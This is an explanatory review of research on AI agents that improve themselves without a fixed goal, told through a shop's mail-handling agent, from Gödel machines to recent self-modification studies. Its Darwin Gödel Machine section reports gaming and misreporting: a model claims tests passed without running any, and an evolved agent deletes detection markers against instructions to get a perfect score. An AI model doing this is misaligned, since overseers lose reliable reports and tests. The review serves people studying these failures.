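The agent doesn't need a stated objective here, but it does need a way to infer her wishes from her behaviour. When she waived the £5 delivery charge, she might have wanted delivery to be free or to make up for a broken parcel. An agent with the wrong theory of why people do things will draw the wrong conclusion and become more confident in it with every case. In a discussion below *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts this as a reasonable criticism. If the mapping from behaviour to preferences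 is inaccurate, which he thinks is quite likely, the agent will learn some other goal, and the result could be catastrophic.

Skalse and Shovelain note that people can talk about "human values" without being able to define them, and ask whether an AI system could aim at something in the same way. They propose a process P that produces a series of utility functions U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each of which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. If the series approaches a limit, U∞, the system's goal is to maximise U∞. In their example of P, a group of simulated human brains spends many subjective years discussing what people want, writes down its best guess and passes its notes to the next group.

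P defines the target, but nobody has to run it. The AI system has to work out as much as it can about where P would end up. In the shop, P might be the owner rereading the past month's replies every month and revising a list of what she cares about, and U∞ would be the list she no longer wants to change. The agent can't know that list tonight, so it should make changes that are good according to most of the lists she might arrive at, such as the ten-day refund note. It should also keep its options open and look for evidence about her, but not at the expense of what she would want.

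The scheme needs a limit, which might not exist. If the owner prefers short replies after a busy month and detailed ones after a quiet month, her lists could alternate forever. Skalse and Shovelain point out that P may also lack facts it needs if it can use only the information available at the start. But if P can ask for new information, such as a survey of customers, the agent may be able to influence the answer and so change its own target. They call the method a partial solution, and add that it would need a very capable system and wouldn't work as it stands with the learning agents of the time.

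### Does a capable agent need a fixed goal?

All these proposals still give the agent something to maximise. Shah questions whether that is necessary. A common argument says that an agent without consistent preferences will make choices that others can exploit, so a very intelligent agent must behave as if it maximised some fixed function. Shah replies that this argument applies only to an agent that already has preferences. A programmer can write a system that picks actions without rating their consequences, however intelligent the system is.

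Shah doesn't claim to know how to build a useful system like this, and he expects AI systems to pursue goals by default because goals are economically efficient. But he lists some alternatives. One is a system that does what people ask and interprets their requests with common sense. If its owner tried to give it a new task, it wouldn't stop her in order to finish the old one, because it would know that she didn't mean that. Another is a set of services that each do a limited job, such as an hour of planning, and then stop.

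Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, answered that agents with goals have advantages too. A body of theory already covers them, they are efficient without extra work, and they don't have to rely on people who can change their minds or be manipulated. Shah replied that a goal also has to come from people, so it would have their faults. Dai thought the goal could come from an idealised version of people instead, and concluded that the two approaches were about equally unpromising.

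A reader in the same discussion, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, pointed out that one can describe anything as maximising something. A rock maximises the extent to which its molecules stay together. If that counts as an objective, then every agent has one, and saying so is uninformative. An acceptance rule or an evaluator is different because the owner can find it in the system, edit it and see the agent modify itself in a different direction.

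In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions the assumption that an AGI, an AI with abilities as general as a person's, will pursue a fixed goal. Many arguments about the dangers of AGI assume it will have a wrapper, an outermost loop that holds one final goal and uses all the system's skills to pursue it. Nothing inside the loop can change the goal. People don't seem to be built like this. They plan across many areas of life, but their goals change, and they often welcome the change. Since humans became so capable without a wrapper, nostalgebraist sees little reason to expect one in a machine. A system without one might be open to persuasion, and so less dangerous.

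Rob Bensinger thinks that an agent's goals may start out unstable but tend to become fixed. He compares an agent with changing goals to Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. If Alice and the werewolf want different things, each will try to restrain the other, or they will agree on a compromise and stick to it. Either way, the result is a more stable goal. Nostalgebraist replied that people who design things have usually learned to avoid fixed goals. An optimiser with no checks on it tends to find extreme solutions that score well on its target but are bad in every other respect, so sensible designers put it inside a larger process that can revise the target. A capable AI considering whether to give itself a fixed goal would have the same reason to hesitate.

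In another answer, Quintin Pope rejects the idea that an agent has one true set of values to discover. He expects learning systems to have many values that apply in different situations and change as new situations arise. When the existing values give no guidance, the system looks for a new value that does, while conflicting as little as possible with the old ones. On this view, an agent could develop a standard for a case nobody had planned for, as people do when they first have to decide which charity to support. Another respondent, TekhneMakre, cautions that a mind with shifting aims would still want most of the things that are useful for almost any aim, so lacking a fixed goal doesn't make it safe.

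These exchanges are informal, and nobody in them reports an experiment. The human example is good evidence that general ability doesn't require a fixed goal, but weaker evidence about a system that can edit itself, since people can't quickly rewrite their own motives.

The mail agent could do something similar with its instructions. If it prefers detail on Monday and brevity on Tuesday, it may add a paragraph to its refund replies one night and delete it the next. Each change is an improvement by that night's standard, but the replies end up where they started. A change of standard can also be a correction, for instance if the agent has noticed that customers don't read the extra paragraph. To tell whether it is, somebody has to judge the earlier and later replies by the same standard.

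## What agents did when told to improve without an objective

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) told an agent to improve itself and let it choose the direction, an instruction much like the shop owner's. They scored it before and after on four tests that it never saw. It got better on two and worse on the other two, so whether it improved overall depends on how much each test counts.

### One run with no direction given

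The agent began as Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model, in a bare harness. The harness passed the task and history to the model, carried out the one action the model chose, added the result to the history and repeated. Unlike the mail agent, this agent could also use a training service to change its weights.

A run had ten rounds of up to three hours each. In every round the agent could read its earlier records, test changes in a workspace and submit a new version of itself. A separate control program checked only that the new version was valid and could run. If it accepted the new version, that version took over the next round. Under the same rule, any note that didn't stop the mail agent from answering would be kept.

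Qu and colleagues gave an instruction a little more specific than the owner's. They asked for better capabilities, so warmer greetings would hardly have counted, and they wanted these without making existing ones worse. They also told the agent to build its own tests of progress.

The agent worked for almost 29 hours and made one accepted change, which was to its harness. It went on testing itself and analysing its failures, but no second change followed, so this run barely tested recursion. The scores were:

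| Test | Contents | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 hard science questions | 65.2% | 73.2% | +8.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 competition mathematics problems | 53.3% | 56.7% | +3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 tasks at a computer's command line | 12.4% | 9.0% | −3.4 |
| SimpleQA | 500 short factual questions | 82.0% | 77.2% | −4.8 |

(The changes are the paper's own figures, so rounding leaves a gap of 0.1 for AIME.)

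### What the change was worth

To get one verdict from four scores, somebody has to give each test a weight. With equal weights, the agent improved slightly:

(8.0 + 3.3 − 3.4 − 4.8) / 4 ≈ +0.8

If only Terminal-Bench and SimpleQA count, it got clearly worse:

(−3.4 − 4.8) / 2 = −4.1

Counting every question equally gives a third result, a net loss of ten correct answers out of 817. The agent gained 16 on GPQA and one on AIME, but lost three on Terminal-Bench and 24 on SimpleQA.

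The mail agent mostly looks up facts and uses tools, so its owner would probably care about the last two tests and want to undo this change. Someone who wanted help with physics problems would keep it. If the tests within each pair are weighted equally, the change is an improvement only when GPQA and AIME together make up more than about 42% of the total weight.

If the instruction to avoid regressions meant allowing no drop on any of the four tests, it ruled out the change. But the agent couldn't apply that rule to tests it couldn't see, and its own checks didn't stop it from submitting.

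Some of these differences could easily be chance. The whole AIME gain is one problem, and Qu and colleagues ran each condition only once, so a second run might have produced a different result. They also describe the GPQA, AIME and SimpleQA scores as averages over three trials. An average over three trials would usually not equal a whole number of correct answers, but every score they report on these tests does. If the scores come from fewer than three trials, they are noisier than that description implies.

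### Stronger improvers didn't settle the matter

Qu and colleagues repeated the open run with two much stronger models as outside improvers, which modified the Qwen agent but not themselves. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the improver, all four scores fell, by 4.6 points on GPQA, 16.6 on AIME, 3.4 on Terminal-Bench and 1.0 on SimpleQA. Of the three open runs, only this one had a clear result, because the agent got worse however the four scores are weighted.

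Sol used 76 minutes of its 30 hours and submitted ten new harnesses. The control program accepted all ten because they all ran, but the agent ended up worse at everything the researchers measured. Qu and colleagues report scores only for the last version, so we can't tell whether one bad change caused the decline or several small ones added up.

GPT-6 Astra took about seven hours and got four harnesses accepted. It raised scores on GPQA by 5.6 points and AIME by 6.7, but lowered them on Terminal-Bench by 1.1 and SimpleQA by 2.2. The equally weighted average gain was about 2.3 points, more than the agent managed by itself. Qu and colleagues suggest that how each improver used its time may partly explain why the stronger models didn't consistently do better.

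### More guidance

In other runs, Qu and colleagues told the agent what to get better at. Some runs named a broad area, which was reasoning, knowledge or "agentic" work with tools. Others named a particular test and let the agent ask for its score while it worked. The agent's scores as its own improver were:

| Test | Start | No direction | Matching broad area | Named test with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
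| AIME 2026 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4% | 9.0% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| SimpleQA | 82.0% | 77.2% | 88.0% | 65.6% |

On Terminal-Bench, each extra piece of guidance raised the score, as one would expect. The AIME scores differed by only one or two problems. On SimpleQA, the agent did best with a broad instruction to use knowledge accurately, but when it had the test's name and its feedback, it ended 16.4 points below where it started. So even an agent given a precise objective and a score to measure it may not improve.

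Telling the agent to improve in one area didn't confine the effects to that area. Its largest AIME gain, 16.7 points or five problems, came when it was told to get better at command-line tasks. When told to reason better, it gained nothing on AIME. With equal weights, the command-line run was the best of all the open and broad-area runs, at about +5.5 points. A single run can't show whether planning and checking carried over to mathematics or the agent was lucky.

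The knowledge run is the best example of recursion. The agent first changed its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. The changed agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, raising the score to 88%. But its GPQA score fell by 12.2 points over the same run. We don't know whether the first change made the agent better at making the second. To find out, Qu and colleagues would have had to let the original agent attempt the training step too.

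The mail agent has one advantage over the agent in the open run. Customers send it 200 real problems a day, so it doesn't have to invent its own to practise on. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a method for an agent that receives a stream of tasks but no correct answers. The agent tries several changes to its harness on each task and also revises its procedure for making them. Having a supply of tasks rules out much of what an agent might do, because there is little reason to keep a change that helps with none of the 200 messages. A later section covers coding agents that choose changes without task scores.

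### Six models that wrote their own instructions

Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gave models even less guidance. Each model began with an empty system prompt, which normally holds the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The model could change this prompt but not its weights. It could draft a new prompt and test it in conversations with a copy of itself, then adopt the draft, drop it, or declare that it had finished.

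Stroganov compared three instructions:

- In the "freedom" runs, he told the model "There is no assigned goal" and left it to decide what to do with the tools, if anything.
- In the "happiness" runs, he asked for a happier version of the model, and specified that he didn't mean a happier user.
- In the "improvement" runs, he asked for a better version and told the model that the meaning of "better" was "entirely up to you to decide".

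In all three, he also told the model that it was free to stop. Six models did three runs with each instruction, which makes 54 runs. Most could go through up to 20 versions. The table gives the number of runs in which the model declared itself finished:

| Model | Released | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | late 2025 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
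| Grok-4 | mid 2025 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | late 2025 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | late 2025 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | mid 2024 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

When told to improve, the two Claude models stopped after one or two versions. GPT-5.1 stopped only once under that instruction, at version 11. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue to version 101, and it still hadn't finished. Grok-4's three improvement runs ended at version 18 or 19 because they hit a limit on text length, so we don't know whether they would have stopped on their own.

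Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on which model is running. That fits Claude and GPT-4o, but the other models responded strongly to the instruction. Excluding the two Claude models, 9 of 12 freedom runs stopped, as did 3 of 12 happiness runs and 1 of 12 improvement runs. Grok-4 went from always stopping to never stopping. Asking for improvement seems to have kept these models running when they would otherwise have stopped.

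This matters to the shop owner because "make yourself better" is the improvement wording. With some models, the mail agent might add two notes and leave the rest of its nights unused. With others, it might rewrite its instructions every night for a year. (Stopping rules as a safeguard belong to the section on limits.)

### What the models changed

GPT-4o mostly replaced words. Between versions 49 and 50 of its longest run, it kept the same eight headings but changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". It called the result a "remarkable evolution". The length stayed between about 200 and 300 words for most of the run, and roughly 30% of the distinct words in each version were new.

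Grok-4 added items to a list. In one version, its only edit was to add the phrase "health literacy", which it described as "a genuine step forward". Gemini-3 Pro kept inventing new characters for itself, including a "Strategic Thought Partner" and an "Insight Engine". GPT-5.1's instructions grew from about 800 words to 2,400.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 88 drafts across its nine runs and adopted only 25, whereas GPT-4o adopted 243 of 252. The Claude models held 14 to 18 test conversations per version, while the two OpenAI models held fewer than three. Careful testing doesn't always lead a model to stop, since Grok-4 reused its old test questions far more often than any other model and never stopped in its improvement runs.

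### Whether the new versions were better

Stroganov then checked whether the changes in the improvement runs had affected the models' answers. He took a test question that a model had asked itself and generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, running on the old prompt, judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced which answer. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. If its verdict changed with the order, Stroganov counted the two answers as indistinguishable.

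| Model | New better | Old better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 18 | 16 | 42 |

Over the 76 comparisons, the new version was about as likely to be worse as better, and more than half the time the judge had no reliable preference. It couldn't distinguish the versions in any of GPT-4o's 20 comparisons, even though these ranged from the first version to the 96th. GPT-5.1 more often made itself worse, and the judge tended to prefer the shorter, more concrete answers from its older prompts.

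Sixteen of the comparisons tested a model's first prompt against no prompt, and the first prompt won nine and lost five. In the other 60, which compared later versions, the new version won nine and lost eleven. Most of Claude's good results come from the first group. The two Claude models made only three later changes in their improvement runs, which gave six comparisons, so the audit provides very little evidence about whether they were right to stop when they did.

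The audit is also weakened by having each model judge its own answers, so it measures whether a model can tell those answers apart. An outside expert might have seen improvements that the model missed, or faults in answers it liked. Stroganov left out Gemini-3 Pro because Google no longer offered it when he did the audit.

None of the models allowed for chance in their own tests. Stroganov searched 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs and found no case in which a model suspected that a difference between two versions might be noise. Suppose the mail agent writes one useless note each night and tests it by comparing replies to a single message, one written with the note and one without. If the replies are equally good and it picks one at random, it will keep about 15 useless notes a month, each with a test result in its favour.

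### Stated values

Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as a value in the prompts from at least five of each model's nine runs. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from the freedom runs for words about deception, domination and seizing power. He found no matches for his original list, and when he read the passages that mentioned harm, all were about avoiding it or helping someone in a crisis.

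This is evidence about what the models wrote. He didn't test whether a model that wrote "honesty" into its instructions became more honest. GPT-4o kept words for these values through 100 rewrites, but the judge saw little change in its answers, which suggests that writing a value down can have little effect on behavior. The mail agent could likewise put honesty at the top of its instructions and still promise refunds within five days because a note contains the wrong figure.

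The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the results for any one of them may not hold for its successors. Each condition also had only three runs, a limitation Stroganov acknowledges. He also discloses that Claude, which does well in the study, helped write the paper, though the logs are public and others can check the counts.

### Agents with no task

Other researchers ran agents without asking them to improve. These experiments show less about self-improvement and more about what an agent does without a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each. Each agent worked in ten cycles, and the note it wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't normally start a conversation. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could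 do what it wanted.

He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3 read about ant colonies, designed an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it read through the code step by step and found four bugs.

In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its own notes instead, then revised the experiment so that it only had to predict the type of action. In the remaining seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 started with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, then moved on to consciousness.

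All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 produced each pattern once. Szeider set the models to give fairly predictable output, which may partly explain why runs with the same model were so alike, though Grok 4's runs varied even with its randomness setting at zero.

No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities, although each could have messaged the operator to do so. This is some evidence against the worry that agents without a goal will seek wider access, but it isn't strong. Ten cycles is a short time, and these agents had nothing to prepare for, unlike an agent told to be ready for anything.

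An agent based on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, chose much duller work. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let it run code and read and write files, and told it to set its own tasks when the user didn't supply one. Over repeated runs it made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for checking square numbers. It usually solved these tasks well, but nobody had needed most of them. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in the text that models learn from.

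Ou (2026) reports something similar in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, based on an informal experiment with coding agents. He gave each agent a clean computer and no goal, and let it run for 42 rounds. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules make patterns grow and die on a grid. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built a to-do list. Ou says he restarted many times and each agent always returned to the same subject, but he doesn't say how many times. After 42 rounds, both programs were too tangled to maintain.

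### Training, wording and tools

The obvious explanation is that dispositions acquired in training supplied the objective. A model trained on thousands of beginners' programming exercises would write another one when nobody asks for anything else. Szeider, and Nachkov and colleagues, both favour explanations of this kind.

The best evidence for it comes from comparisons in which only the model changes. Stroganov gave six models the same words and tools, and they did very different things, so the words and tools alone can't explain the differences. He also asked five of the models about their values directly, without letting them edit anything. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than they resembled the other models' answers. The margins were small, though, from 0.03 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

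In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a pattern typical of that model, whatever the topic. An agent that rereads its own notes at night is in a somewhat similar position, so it may also settle into patterns typical of its model.

But "the model" here may also include hidden instructions and safety filters that the company added to it, which Stroganov couldn't see or remove. His questions about values would have passed through these too, so the answers don't rule out their influence.

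The wording of the instruction also made a difference. Stroganov's models named the user in 99% of their prompts on average when he asked for a better version, but in only 31% when he asked for a happier one. In Ou's experiment, Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulation. When given one more guideline, to spend 80% of the effort on existing work and 20% on new ideas, it kept the same subject but gradually moved into more advanced mathematics.

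Instructions that sound empty can still push an agent in some direction. Szeider told his agents that they were "designed for continuous exploration", which makes reflection and research more likely than tidying the memory store or doing nothing. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) records a week in the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work in a shared online space. The organiser let the agents choose their goals but urged them "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". The agents produced an archive of their own history, a large handbook and dozens of essays, according to a language model's summary that may contain mistakes. Because they had been urged to keep working, we can infer little from their constant activity about whether they would otherwise have stopped.

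Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that in other weeks the Village agents chose goals ranging from having philosophical conversations with people to building a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day. The Village isn't a controlled experiment, so it can't separate the effects of the models, the instructions and the other agents. In Ko and Geiping's debates between different models, some models drew their partners towards their own habits and others changed easily, which suggests that other agents can influence an agent's behaviour.

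Tools and memory are the third candidate. Szeider's agents could write but not run anything, which favours essays and plans over working software. Nachkov and colleagues' agent sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded doing it. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. It also rarely explored its files unless told to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones.

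The studies support the view that training is the main reason different models behave differently under the same conditions. They don't support the stronger claim that training alone sets the direction, because the same model behaved differently when the wording or memory changed. None of the studies changed one part of a model's training while keeping the wording and tools the same. A better test would do this with an open model, because researchers can see all its instructions.

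Without such a test, the shop owner could still give her one-line instruction to three different models, let each work on a copy of the shop's records for a week, and compare their lists of proposed improvements before any change reached customers. If one list is about tone, another about late parcels and the third about a new filing system for notes, the choice of model has been determining what "better" means in her shop.

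## Deciding by proof or by test which changes to keep

After a model proposes improvements, an acceptance rule decides which to keep. The strictest rule anyone has designed keeps a change only if the agent first proves that it helps. Existing systems rely on tests, which are much easier to carry out than proofs, but a useless change can pass a test by luck or by interfering with it.

### The Gödel machine

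*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with two components. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

The designer has to supply a utility function, which says how good a situation is for the machine. A typical one is:

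u = expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life

The machine may later replace this function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one.

The designer also writes axioms, which are statements the machine may use without proving them. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, which events bring rewards or penalties, and what the designer knows about the environment. Others cover arithmetic, probability, the machine's initial code and the utility function. A program can contain a full description of itself without infinite regress, just as some programs can print their own text.

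The searcher then tries small programs that write proofs. These programs can add only axioms, observations of the machine's own memory and statements that follow from earlier ones, so every inference is valid. The search runs in phases, and in phase i a program with probability P gets 2^i × P steps. Shorter programs have higher probabilities. In phase 10, for example, a program with probability 1/8 gets 128 steps and one with probability 1/1,024 gets a single step.

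The machine rewrites itself when it has proved the target theorem:

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later. Suppose the mail agent were a Gödel machine with 100 days left to run and a reward of 1 for each correct reply. It now gets 180 replies right each day, and if it keeps searching, it will find a rewrite in ten days that raises this to 190. Keeping the current code for now therefore yields a total reward of 10 × 180 + 90 × 190 = 18,900.

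One rewrite available today would raise the figure to 185 immediately but delete the searcher. It is worth only 100 × 185 = 18,500, so the machine rejects it. A second rewrite also reaches 185 but keeps the searcher, so the later improvement to 190 still happens. It is worth 10 × 185 + 90 × 190 = 18,950, and the machine adopts it as soon as it has a proof.

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if a Gödel machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it makes to itself is worth more than waiting for its proof searcher to find another. The machine therefore never makes a small improvement that would prevent a larger one.

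"Optimal" here means optimal for the given utility function and axioms. Schmidhuber mentions an extreme case in which the reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because repeating the action doesn't require it.

### What proof leaves out

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic can't prove some true statements. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine therefore has to ignore improvements that it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this because, he says, humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often keep a change without proof because it worked when they tried it.

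One practical obstacle to building a useful Gödel machine is the time it takes to search for proofs. Incompleteness is probably not what stops anybody. In a language with ten instructions, Schmidhuber's simplest scheme gives a proof-writing program 100 instructions long a probability of 10^−100, so the searcher may need about 10^100 times as many steps as that program would take by itself. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that this was worthwhile. Some such proofs may be short, such as a proof that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the brief time it takes to install the change.

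The other obstacle is writing the axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that for realistic AI systems it is impossible to prove that a change will help overall. A new testing tool, for example, may or may not help an agent, depending on how its language model was trained and what other tools it has. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would let the mail agent derive how its model will respond to a new note.

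Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty, so the machine could prove that a change is better on average. But the axioms about the environment would still have to be right. If the owner wrongly wrote, as an axiom, that banks pay refunds within five days, the agent could produce a valid proof in favour of the wrong refund note.

### Undoing changes that didn't pay

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an older rule that needs neither a proof nor a separate test. The agent changes itself first. The success-story algorithm then periodically compares how fast rewards have come in since each change, and undoes a change if rewards have not come in faster.

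Suppose the mail agent counts thank-you messages as reward. It gets 10 a day for ten days and then makes change A. For the next ten days it gets 15 a day, then it makes change B, and for ten more days it gets 12. On day 30 the rates are:

since the start: 370 / 30 = 12.3 a day

since change A: 270 / 20 = 13.5 a day

since change B: 120 / 10 = 12 a day

The algorithm starts with the latest change, B. Rewards have come in more slowly since B than since A, so it undoes B. Rewards have come in faster since A than over the agent's whole life, so it keeps A for now.

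An early change gets credit for later ones it made possible, because its rate covers everything up to the present. Schmidhuber (2011) writes in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that early changes "set the stage for later ones". An improved procedure for reviewing old mail might do nothing for a week and then prove useful many times over.

But the rule can't separate the effect of a change from everything else that happened at the same time. If B came just before a postal strike, customers had less reason to be thankful, and the algorithm may have removed a good change. Each bad change also affects customers until the algorithm undoes it. Replaying old messages with and without the change would avoid both problems, and the later systems do something similar.

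### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a programming test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which has a language model with fixed weights and two simple tools, for running commands and editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps.

It first picks a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a fraction α of its test tasks and already has n working children gets the weight:

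w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours agents that score well and the second favours agents that have had few children. Take three agents:

| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

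B is the most likely parent although A scores higher, and even C gets a turn now and then.

In the second step, a separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child. In the third step, the system tests the child on ten tasks, and then on more if it does well enough. Finally, the system stores the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

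The rule for entering the archive is almost as lax as the one in Qu and colleagues' open runs, but here a weak child can stay without becoming the only starting point. Its score affects how often it produces children of its own.

### Scores and comparisons

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

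Many of the changes were sensible engineering. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, and a descendant learned to replace a single passage. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts missing. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 tasks that the system used during the run:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
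|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system hardly improved. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, which helps explain why. The simple acceptance rule from the first section, which keeps a change only if it raises the score, would have rejected both.

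In the third row, the first agent made all the changes and never got better at making them, yet the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained. So well over half the gain came from repeated attempts and selection, and at most 11 points came from recursion, meaning better agents writing the next changes. The full run also had more resources, costing about $22,000 compared with $10,000 for the version without self-improvement. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole ten-point gap there.

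SWE-bench has since lost much of its value as a measure. Zhang and colleagues already thought that language models had probably seen it in training. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the Verified version, which Zhang and colleagues used, was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Since the first and last agents used the same model, memorised answers could have helped both, so the rise in score is better evidence of improvement than the final score of 50%.

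Tests that played no part in the run provide stronger evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent reached 59.5%, against 19.0% for the first agent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot with the model o3-mini gained only about one point over the first agent when both used Claude models. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvements carry over, but a gain of one point is weak support.

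### A perfect score for removing the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its history was very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect this, the harness added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A checking program searched the model's own text for those markers, which would be there only if the model was imitating a tool call. The agents couldn't see the checking program while they edited their code. An agent could score up to 2 points on each of three tasks, and the system ran for 150 rounds.

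One agent averaged 1.67, partly by removing invented tool calls from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes in its line of descent, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The checking program found no markers, so it reported no invented tool calls.

This is a clear case of gaming the evaluator. It happened even though the checker was hidden, because the agents could still edit the log it depended on. Zhang and colleagues found that it happened more often when the agents could read the checking code. The mail agent could game its evaluator in the same way if its owner counted the messages filed under "complaint" and let the agent edit the filing rules.

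The researchers caught the trick by reading the code change. A person had to compare the perfect score with the original goal, which was to reduce fabricated tool calls.

### How forty useless edits produce a winner

A test can also mislead when nobody interferes with it. Suppose the mail agent writes forty edits to its instructions, all of them worthless. It tries each one on 100 tasks, and with or without an edit it has an independent 50% chance on every task. The true score of each edit is therefore 50%, but the measured scores vary, with a standard deviation of:

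√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

The best of forty such scores is, on average, about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean:

50 + 2.16 × 5 ≈ 61

The agent can expect the best of its forty edits to score about 61%, which looks like a gain of 11 points. There is a 68% chance that at least one edit scores 60% or more. If the agent had tried only ten edits, it would expect a best score of about 58%, so the false gain grows with the number of edits tried.

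A held-out test exposes the error. The owner sets aside 100 other tasks that weren't used to choose the edit, and the agent tests only the winning edit on them. Its expected score is 50%, because the luck that made it the winner won't necessarily recur. The chance that it scores 61% or more again is about 2%.

The held-out test is reliable only if its tasks aren't used to choose the edit. If the agent tries all forty edits on the new tasks and keeps the best, it is again choosing and testing an edit on the same tasks. Reusing the same 100 tasks every night and dropping whatever fails causes the same problem more slowly. The owner needs a supply of fresh tasks, and 200 new messages a day would provide it, as long as somebody can say what the right replies are.

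A false winner also does harm later. Suppose the agent records 61% as the score to beat, and the next night it writes an edit that truly raises its success rate to 55%. That edit has only about a 10% chance of scoring above 61% on 100 tasks, so the agent will probably reject it and keep the worthless one. Retesting the first winner would bring its score back towards 50% and give the better edit a fair chance.

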